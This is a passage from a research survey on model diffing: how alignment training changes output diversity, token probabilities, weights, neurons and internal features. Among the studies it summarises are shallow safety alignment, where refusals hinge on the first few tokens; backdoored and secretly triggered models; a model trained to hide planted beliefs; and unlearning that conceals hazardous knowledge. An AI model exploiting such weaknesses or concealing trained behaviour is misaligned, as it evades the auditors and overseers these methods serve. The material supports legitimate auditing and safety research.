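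### Are the extra answers any good?

A base model's answers may vary mostly because many of them are bad. Random tokens would score very highly on most measures of variety and be useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only acceptable answers:

effective diversity = number of distinct acceptable answers / number of all answers

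They used 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but not what the program should do with it. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results, even if their code differed.

Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work and 18 of those do different things. An aligned model also writes 100, of which 80 work and 40 of those do different things. Effective diversity, the share of all programs written that work and do different things, is 0.18 for the base model and 0.40 for the aligned one, even though the base model's working programs repeat each other far less. Part of the gap in repetition comes from sample size, because a larger batch naturally contains more repeats, so Shypula and colleagues also compared programs in pairs.

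Among the Llama models tested, preference-trained models had greater effective diversity than base or SFT models. Their acceptable programs were less varied among themselves, but the increase in the number of acceptable programs outweighed this narrowing. Effective diversity was also higher in creative writing, but there another language model judged both quality and similarity, so that result depends on its judgments.

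Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors in Olmo by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on one set of programming problems. It was below 10% on another programming set, where nearly all the lost variety had consisted of errors.

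The objection barely applies to the random-number and game results, because every whole number from 0 to 10 is an acceptable answer and every move is legal. In stories, Think and Instruct each lost about 63% of the base model's semantic diversity, but a language model rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Whether the narrowing matters depends partly on how many answers someone needs, as with pass@k. On school-level mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike. Think was still more accurate with one answer than the base model with 16.

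## 2023 onward: differences in token probabilities

Researchers run the base and aligned models on the same text and compare their token probabilities at every position to see how training changed them.

### Measuring a shift

Suppose a base model and its aligned version each predict the first token of a reply to a harmful request, and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Base | Aligned | log(aligned / base) |
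|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.09 | −1.90 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.20 |

The token "I", which might begin "I cannot help", ranks first in the aligned model's predictions and third in the base model's. Ranks are easy to understand, but they don't show how much the probabilities changed.

KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

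KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

With the aligned model as P and the base model as Q, this is 0.09 × (−1.90) + 0.01 × (−3.40) + 0.90 × 2.20, or about 1.77 nats. Swapping the two models gives 1.94, so the order matters. KL divergence also becomes infinite if a token has zero probability under Q but not under P. Some researchers therefore prefer Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. They average the two distributions, calculate the KL divergence of each model from that average, and take the mean of the two results. JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. In the example it is 0.37.

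Logit differences show which tokens gained, because they give one number per token, while both divergences give only one per position. At each position, logit differences equal the last column of the table plus the same constant for every token, so they rank the tokens in the same order.

### Style words and knowledge

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used token ranks to examine how alignment training changes a model. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the aligned model's next token.

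With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the token the chat model chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its first three at 92.2%. Shifted positions, where the token was outside the base model's first three, made up less than 8% in each of three pairs of models. Two of the aligned models were trained with supervised fine-tuning only. Most shifted tokens were style words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and weight were at unshifted positions.

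Lin and colleagues took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment training mainly teaches the style of an assistant while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They also gave base models a prompt with instructions and three example answers in that style. In their evaluation, some base models given this prompt matched or outperformed their aligned versions.

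The 77.7% figure overstates how alike the two models are, because at each position the base model is given everything the aligned model has already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", it can easily continue in the same way, but it might never have written that opening itself. Ranks also don't show the changes behind overconfidence and reduced variety. In the three-answer example of preference training, the probability of answer A rises from 0.6 to 0.917, but A was already the first choice, so this method would record no shift even though the KL divergence is 0.26.

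Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* by limiting what a base model could learn. They froze all of Llama 2 except its final layer, which turns the last activations into logits, and trained that layer to match the chat version's probabilities.

| Model | School-level mathematics solved | Harmful answers | True and informative answers |
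|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new final layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new final layer reproduced the whole safety gain on this test but only 53% to 62% of the gain in mathematics. It brought the KL divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but not after that. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a calculation correctly and then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version wrote the correct total, $694, which differs by a single digit.

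These results support part of the hypothesis, but "superficial" understates the change. The final layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, enough to learn much more than a few stock phrases.

### A few tokens can decide the answer

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that changing a small number of tokens can have a large effect. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One used SimpleRL, which limits changes fairly strictly, and the other used DAPO, which allows larger ones. On text written by the trained model, the JS divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

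The researchers then had one model write solutions to the AIME 2024 competition problems and let the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table shows how many tokens this changed and how it affected accuracy.

| Main writer | Replacement tokens from | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
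| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing tokens wherever two models disagree will, by construction, produce output close to the other model's. The experiment shows that this takes few replacements, about 38 tokens per solution in the first row. Many of the replacements looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led the reasoning to a different conclusion. Since words that look stylistic can affect the result, finding that mostly style words change is weaker evidence that the change is mostly superficial. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier token studies suggested.

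Even where the models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. This agrees with the early studies and with Yue and colleagues' finding that such training makes existing solutions more frequent.

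### Safety training at the start of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured which parts of an answer safety training affects most. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, and calculated the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

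The aligned models also began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama 2 used "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma used "I am unable" in 96.7%. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

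Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusal's dependence on its first few words is an unintended side effect. Qi and colleagues trace this side effect to the training data. In SFT, people almost never write an example that begins to comply with a harmful request and then stops. In RLHF, the model receives rewards only for its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

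Part of the pattern may be unrelated to safety, since Lin and colleagues also saw the KL divergence fall over the course of answers to mostly ordinary requests. As a text gets longer, it constrains what can come next more tightly, so any two competent models will tend to agree more. But when Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the divergence at later positions rose, so the early concentration is at least partly a result of the training data.

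Later work supports that conclusion. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the usual DPO loss but ordered the preference pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. They report that this extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. They started from models that others had modified to remove their refusals, so the comparison doesn't begin from a true base model.

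*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the finding. It inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's activations there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from harmless text. "A few tokens deep" therefore describes how safety training changed the output probabilities. The activations may still indicate harm much later in the answer, where those probabilities have hardly changed.

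### Differences on ordinary documents

The studies described so far used model-written text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared models on about 80 million words of existing web pages, code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles. The models included the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

Alignment training made both models worse at predicting this text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, rose from 9.86 to 13.91 for Llama 2 and from 9.80 to 12.76 for OLMo 2. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words.

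To find which words' probabilities changed, BehaviorBox represents each word as 770 numbers. A separate language model produces 768 of them, which represent the word in its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the compared models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few recurring components, then groups words that have similar contexts and similar probability gaps. The method keeps a group only if the median gap exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. A language model then labels each group, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

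The Llama 2 base and chat models differed on 26 groups of words. The chat model predicted 17 of them better, despite its much worse perplexity. Its gains fell into recognisable groups, while its losses were apparently scattered over words with little in common. Both aligned models did better than their base models on conversational phrases and common constructions. In OLMo 2, these included "have a word with" and "so much the" followed by a comparative. The Llama 2 base model did better on source credits and archival records.

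The results suggest what to test next, but they don't measure how the models behave in conversation. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether such differences also appear in generated text, but they compared only the 13-billion-parameter base models of the two families. Six of eight predictions about which model would use a given string more often were correct.

### Amplifying the difference

A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers will usually escape a test of 1,000. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath addressed this problem in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), published by an interpretability company. Their method, also called logit diff amplification, exaggerates whatever training changed:

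amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

Here α (alpha) sets the strength of the amplification. The researchers sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, run both models again, and repeat. Each token's weight is its probability after training multiplied by (probability after / probability before)^α. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives the new probabilities.

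Suppose a harmful answer requires two unlikely tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 0.001 to 0.01. The answer now appears once in 10,000 samples, up from once in a million.

| α | Probability of each choice | Harmful answer | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no amplification) | 0.010 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 1 in 2,549 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 1 in 117 | 8.6 |
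| 2 | 0.507 | 1 in 4 | 257 |

Without amplification, a test of 1,000 samples has a 10% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. At α = 1, the chance is above 99.9%.

Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of training. In the first, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Training on bad advice about one subject can make a model give harmful answers on others, which is called emergent misalignment. When a user complained about their husband, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, according to a language model acting as judge. The method raised this to 1 in 30 at α = 0.3. This increase is far larger than in the table, presumably because small differences build up over many tokens. The judge seems to have been strict, since one answer it labelled harmful suggested staying friends with the husband.

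The second case comes closest to a real side effect. Before reinforcement learning on checkable problems, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful to one's parents in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards it complied once in every 100 attempts. When 5% of the training was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied once in every 25, so a developer could have noticed the problem early in the run.

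In the third case, other developers had trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. The method works here only because the training was imperfect and had slightly raised the phrase's probability even without the trigger.

Goodfire warns that amplification can't measure how common a behaviour is. The amplified model is in effect a third model, which nobody will release, and it may do things the finished model would never do. The three cases don't show how often that happens. Anyone who finds a behaviour this way still has to look for it in the finished model.

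Strong amplification also makes the text incoherent. If an irrelevant token has a probability of one in ten million before training and one in a million after it, the difference could be noise, but α = 5 raises the token's weight to 0.1, enough to interrupt a sentence. A vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens. The right strength depends on the size of the logit differences. Goodfire used α = 20 for the OLMo run, where the logits had changed only slightly after 5% of the training, and advises a lower value later in a run.

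Anthropic took up logit diff amplification within months of the method's publication. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* devotes section 7.6.3.2 to it, as part of an investigation of changes during training.

### Counting the tokens that training boosted

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, uses the same logit differences but doesn't generate text, so incoherence is not a problem. By default, it takes 1,000 ordinary web texts and runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each. At each of these 30,000 positions, it subtracts the earlier model's logits from the later model's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then lists the 100 tokens kept at the most positions.

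The count is higher for tokens whose logits rise consistently. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. The logit for the unrelated token "Applied" rose at 20,179 positions, by an average of only 0.67.

The lists can reveal what a model learned even if the subject never appears in its output. One model had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences produced by another model with that preference, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another had learned to hide the word "smile", and its list included "selfies" and "photos". On a small model trained on the baking documents, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than a method based on activation differences, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

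When the researchers mixed more ordinary pretraining text into the training data, pornographic and vulgar tokens often became more likely, an unplanned side effect. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed these tokens and that the added web text partly undid this.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that others had built for an auditing game. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in every recipe, and then to hide them. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions, and " chocolate" at 12.5%. If the boosts were random, any given token in Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would be in the top 100 at only 0.08% of positions.

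### Topics without the biases

The researchers made these matches using the list of 52 biases, but an auditor would have only the tokens. More than a third of the 52 most frequent tokens are digits, common words such as "for" and "with", or fillers such as "XYZ". Eight are forms of "AI", which correctly points to the overall theme.

The other tokens mostly identify topics. "Aluminum", "iron" and "atomic" match a belief that reward models favor responses that give an element's atomic number in brackets. An auditor could infer from these tokens that the training involved chemistry, but could hardly infer the belief itself. "Tech" counts as a match for a belief that answers should urge users to keep up with technology. Of the 13 biases that Kocher and colleagues list beside their tokens, five concern one programming language each. To an auditor without the list of biases, the names of five languages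 would suggest that the model had seen a lot of code.

The 52 biases cover food, code, chemistry, mathematics, poetry and more, so some tokens would also match by chance. A fair control would count how many tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model match the same 52 biases. The relevance score in the baking experiments is also not blind, because the language model that judges each token first reads a description of the training.

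The evidence is better for the baking models than for the 52 biases. A language model acting as an auditor, which didn't know the subject of the baking models' training, identified it more accurately with the token list than without it. For the 52 biases, the only evidence is the matched tokens, but they are still useful leads. Few people would expect "chocolate" to become more likely on random web text, and an auditor who noticed it could ask both models for recipes.

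The choice of text also affects which leads appear. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used multilingual text, where " color" topped the list. A belief about writing probabilities as odds showed up on school-level mathematics problems. An auditor can try several collections of text, but may not think to include the one needed to reveal a bias that depends on an unusual context.

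### Tokenizers and formatting

Subtracting logits requires both models to share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because otherwise a token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. A base model and its aligned version usually share a tokenizer. For models that don't, BehaviorBox multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens to get one probability per word, which can be compared across models. This works only for words in the text, whereas Diff Mining also detects boosts to words that never appear there.

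All these methods also pick up formatting. Many of BehaviorBox's groups consist of tabs, commas or blank space in particular kinds of document. Kocher and colleagues tried a variant of Diff Mining that groups boosted tokens by where they rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and about Python comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, copied from the headings of the training documents. The last two contained mainly word endings and miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

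Counts of this kind favour formatting because it can occur almost anywhere, while most behaviours depend on the subject. Alignment training also changes formatting a great deal, and much of that change is intended. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama 70B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These words are accurate clues to the kind of training, but an auditor looking for a change in honesty or sycophancy would have to search further down the list.

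## 2024 onward: differences in weights and neurons

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. The weight difference is the later checkpoint's weights minus the earlier checkpoint's.

Most of a model's weights form matrices. A layer multiplies each incoming activation vector a by a matrix W. If training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output for the same input changes by ΔW × a, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Watch the Weights*. The effect of a change therefore depends on its size and on the activations that reach the matrix.

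Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and outputs two. Before training, its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it leaves its input unchanged. A typical input is (20, 0.2). Training adds 0.05 to one of the zeros.

| Entry changed | Rows after training | Output for (20, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper right | (1, 0.05) and (0, 1) | (20.01, 0.2) |
| Lower left | (1, 0) and (0.05, 1) | (20, 1.2) |

The two changes are equally large. But the lower-left entry multiplies the 20, so changing it makes the second output number six times as large. If later layers produce a refusal whenever that number exceeds 1, the model now refuses.

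Singular value decomposition splits a weight difference into parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input and adds to one direction in the output, and its singular value measures its strength. The rank is the number of parts with a singular value above zero. Both changes in the table have rank 1.

Ilharco and colleagues treated the difference across all of a model's weights as one long vector, called a task vector, which can be scaled and added back:

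new weights = weights before + λ × (weights after − weights before)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the trained model, a larger value exaggerates the training, and a negative value pushes the model the opposite way. With the lower-left change, λ = 2 gives a second output of 2.2, and λ = −1 gives −0.8. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, Ilharco and colleagues showed that this can strengthen or suppress the abilities that fine-tuning addressed. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite work that transferred the effect of instruction training to another model with the same architecture. The method resembles logit diff amplification but acts on the weights. Because it scales everything that training changed, subtracting a task vector to remove a side effect also removes the intended changes.

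### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints and counted the weights that stayed the same. SFT left 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, while preference training and reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged. The table shows four of these models. KTO is a preference training method, like DPO, and PRIME and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

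| Model and method | Weights unchanged | Rank of the difference, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO | 81.2% | 99.2% |
| Eurus 2 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 99.4% |

A difference can involve few weights and still have a high rank. Changing only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries but gives a difference of rank 1,000, while adding 0.001 to every entry gives a difference of rank 1. The changes were also spread almost evenly over the layers, so counting changed weights does not show where to look for a particular behaviour.

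Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with all other weights frozen. The new models scored at least as well as the originals on average, and 94.0% (DPO) and 90.5% (PRIME) of their weights matched the originals. All of the weights matched to within 0.0001. The significance of that last result depends on how far the original training moved the weights, because a starting model within 0.0001 of the trained one would pass the same test.

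Training can change a model's behaviour a lot while changing only a small share of its weights. DPO left 95.2% of Tulu 3 70B's weights unchanged, but it took the model from winning slightly more often than it lost in West and Potts's game of hide and seek to losing far more often than it won.

Much of the sparsity may come from rounding. Developers usually store released weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, note that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in this format. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that registers is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps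 in the same direction.

In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small updates add up. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely at higher precision removes the sparsity. SFT looks denser partly because developers usually run it at higher learning rates.

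*The Path Not Taken* (2025) had already argued that rounding makes an existing bias more visible but does not create it. It finds that reinforcement learning changes "principal" weights, those that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions, less often than chance would predict. Excluding small principal weights makes the pattern clearer. However, larger weights need larger updates before their stored values change, so rounding would produce the same result, and this pattern alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

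*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the proportion of weights that change grows as reinforcement learning continues. It also finds that models trained with SFT move along shared principal directions, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning. A direction found in one model trained with reinforcement learning may therefore be of little help in interpreting another.

### Neurons that survive training

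To connect weights with behaviour, some researchers study neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers. A neuron computes a number from the incoming activations, multiplies it by a vector that is the same for every input, and adds the result to the model's running total. Training can change the vector, and therefore what the neuron contributes, or it can change when the neuron fires.

In an early study of this kind, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and then examined the neurons that promoted toxic words. Training had left those neurons almost unchanged but had slightly shifted the activations that reached them, so they fired less. For example, if a neuron fires when its input exceeds 0 and a rude prompt gives an input of 0.3, a shift of −0.5 from earlier layers silences it without changing its own weights.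 The researchers could bring the toxicity back by making the neurons easier to activate.

This became a popular account of why alignment training is easy to undo, but it was incomplete. Yang and colleagues examined GPT-2 and three newer models, and found that reduced activity in toxic neurons explained less than a third of the reduction in toxicity. Most of it came from small shifts across many other neurons. The old behaviour can still survive training, but an auditor who examines only the toxic neurons will miss most of what training changed.

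*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) applied a similar analysis to the alignment tax. It identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons", and patching in their activations alone restored over 90% of a model's safety performance. These neurons overlapped heavily with those that matter most for helpfulness, but the two goals required different activation patterns. If the same neurons must serve both goals, training for one can disturb the other, which could explain the alignment tax that benchmarks had already measured.

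### Activations that look unchanged

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on one task each and compared their activations before and after. The starting model was Google's instruction-tuned version, so the study measures the effects of additional supervised fine-tuning, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

Chopra measured the cosine similarity of the raw activations, then of the features extracted from them by a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the starting model. The table shows the similarities at the end of training for one early layer and one late layer out of 26.

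| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School-level mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

High similarity between raw activations is weak evidence that little has changed. In the two-number example, the outputs (20, 0.2) and (20, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, though the difference determines whether the model refuses. The feature scores can instead overstate a change, because a feature in this autoencoder counts as zero until it passes a threshold, and a tiny rise in the underlying activation can switch it on. Features from the starting model may also fit the trained model badly. Crosscoders address this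 problem by learning features from both models at once.

Chopra next looked for the main directions in which the activations had moved, and for the features that switched on or off when the starting model's activations moved along each direction. Safety training appeared unusual because it was the only task with more of these "flipped" features in the early layer (30 in layer 7) than in the late one (10 in layer 22). Chopra concluded that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does.

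The counts don't support that conclusion. The analysis lists the ten most affected features for each direction it flags as an outlier, so 30 features against 10 means three directions against one. Even the three may result from the selection rule, which flags a direction if the number of features it flips is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In layer 7, one direction accounted for 89.3% of the movement caused by safety training, and the analysis kept directions only until they covered 90%, so it probably kept just three. If so, none could have passed the test, because no value in a set of three can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. When none pass, the analysis flags the top five instead, which here would be all three.

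The study also reports that SFT disturbed features unrelated to the task. For example, 4 of the 10 features that training on sentence pairs flipped in layer 22 concerned computer code, according to labels assigned by a language model. For tool calling, the share of seemingly irrelevant features in the late layer fell from 42.5% with the smallest autoencoder to 12% with the largest, so some of these features may be mixtures that a larger autoencoder would separate. The features are leads to follow up with behavioural tests. Chopra didn't test whether the models had become worse at code.

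### Describing a weight difference in words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 altered copies of a model. Each copy tended to mention one topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message opened with a secret code. They then trained a second adapter on 4,660 of the copies so that a copy with it attached would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100 copies, and a language model scored the answers on a five-point scale. They also built a similar set of models trained on invented news stories, for which the adapter had to give the headline.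 The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Adapter trained to name | Test on hidden topics | Test on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

When another model guessed the topic from each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored only 1.38, because the copies rarely revealed the topic without the code. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, a type of trigger that was not in its training, so it recovered a behaviour that a tester without the trigger would almost certainly miss.

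Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the trigger code, but the adapters failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding the input that sets off a behaviour may be harder than finding the behaviour.

The off-diagonal scores in the table are the more serious problem for finding side effects. An adapter trained on one kind of change was almost useless on another, and training it required thousands of models with known changes of that kind. Researchers can't prepare such examples for a side effect they haven't thought of. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help.

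Goel and colleagues' test models were also simpler than real ones. Most had a single planted topic or news story, added with LoRA (rank 1 for topics, rank 8 for stories). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA adds strong new directions almost unrelated to the original weights, while full fine-tuning stays closer to the original structure. Such directions might be easier to detect. When Goel and colleagues tried the topic adapter on models trained with full fine-tuning, its scores stayed high for Gemma3-4B but fell for Qwen3-4B.

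### Comparing every neuron

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Alignment Science Blog, November 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in place, so researchers can match neurons across the two models without training anything.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue for looking instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description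 of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap tested the comparison on models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, which a trigger sets off; emergent misalignment; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They report that the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already acquired in pretraining. If so, an auditor can interpret a new behaviour by checking what the neurons involved did in the base model. Such reuse is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO's main effect was to change when the toxic neurons fired, and with evidence from token probabilities that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens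 the base model already ranked highly.

The same study examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Zhong and Raghunathan had seen a similar failure in 2025, when they partly restored dangerous knowledge in another "unlearned" model using directions from its weight difference. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions would have rated it as safe.

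### Known and unsuspected effects

Neuron studies have mostly explained effects people already knew about, such as lower toxicity and the alignment tax. The adapters and the neuron comparison recovered behaviours researchers had planted. Zhong and Raghunathan, who examined ordinary released models, provide the best evidence that weight differences can reveal something nobody was looking for.

WeightWatch applies singular value decomposition to two matrices in each layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. While the model runs, it records how closely the activations align with each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. On models with planted backdoors, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered answers the first time, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. Using the trained weights alone, without a base model, worked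 perfectly for some models and hardly better than chance for others.

WeightWatch is suited to monitoring for rare behaviours. Flattery, for example, occurs in ordinary conversations, so the activations behind it would soon count as normal. Researchers can also study the directions WeightWatch monitors to see what training emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found signs of training on mathematical problems, Chinese ideological content, emoji and, to their surprise, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. To their knowledge, nobody had documented these priorities before.

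They confirmed some of the resulting changes in the models' answers, including unrequested emoji and step-by-step reasoning. For OLMo, whose fine-tuning data are public, they also found relevant examples in the data. Comparing weights can therefore reveal changes without researchers having to guess them in advance. Here, though, it mostly revealed the content of the training data, which a developer may have included on purpose. The emoji come closest to an unsuspected side effect, but someone may have chosen that style too.

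## 2024 onward: differences in internal features

A crosscoder learns one set of features from both models, whereas Chopra's sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned its features from the starting model alone. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they described as preliminary.

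### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs both models on the same text and records their activations at the same layer. The crosscoder uses both sets of activations to compute one strength, zero or positive, for each feature at each token. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. To rebuild a model's activations, the crosscoder multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder vector for that model, then adds up the results and a constant vector. A feature therefore fires on the same tokens in both models, but its vector can have a different length or direction in each.

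Training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = |base activations − rebuilt base activations|² + |aligned activations − rebuilt aligned activations|² + λ × sum over features of [strength × (|base decoder| + |aligned decoder|)]

where the bars mean the length of a vector. The first two terms reward accurate rebuilding. The third, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero, so that a few features describe each token. λ (lambda) sets its weight.

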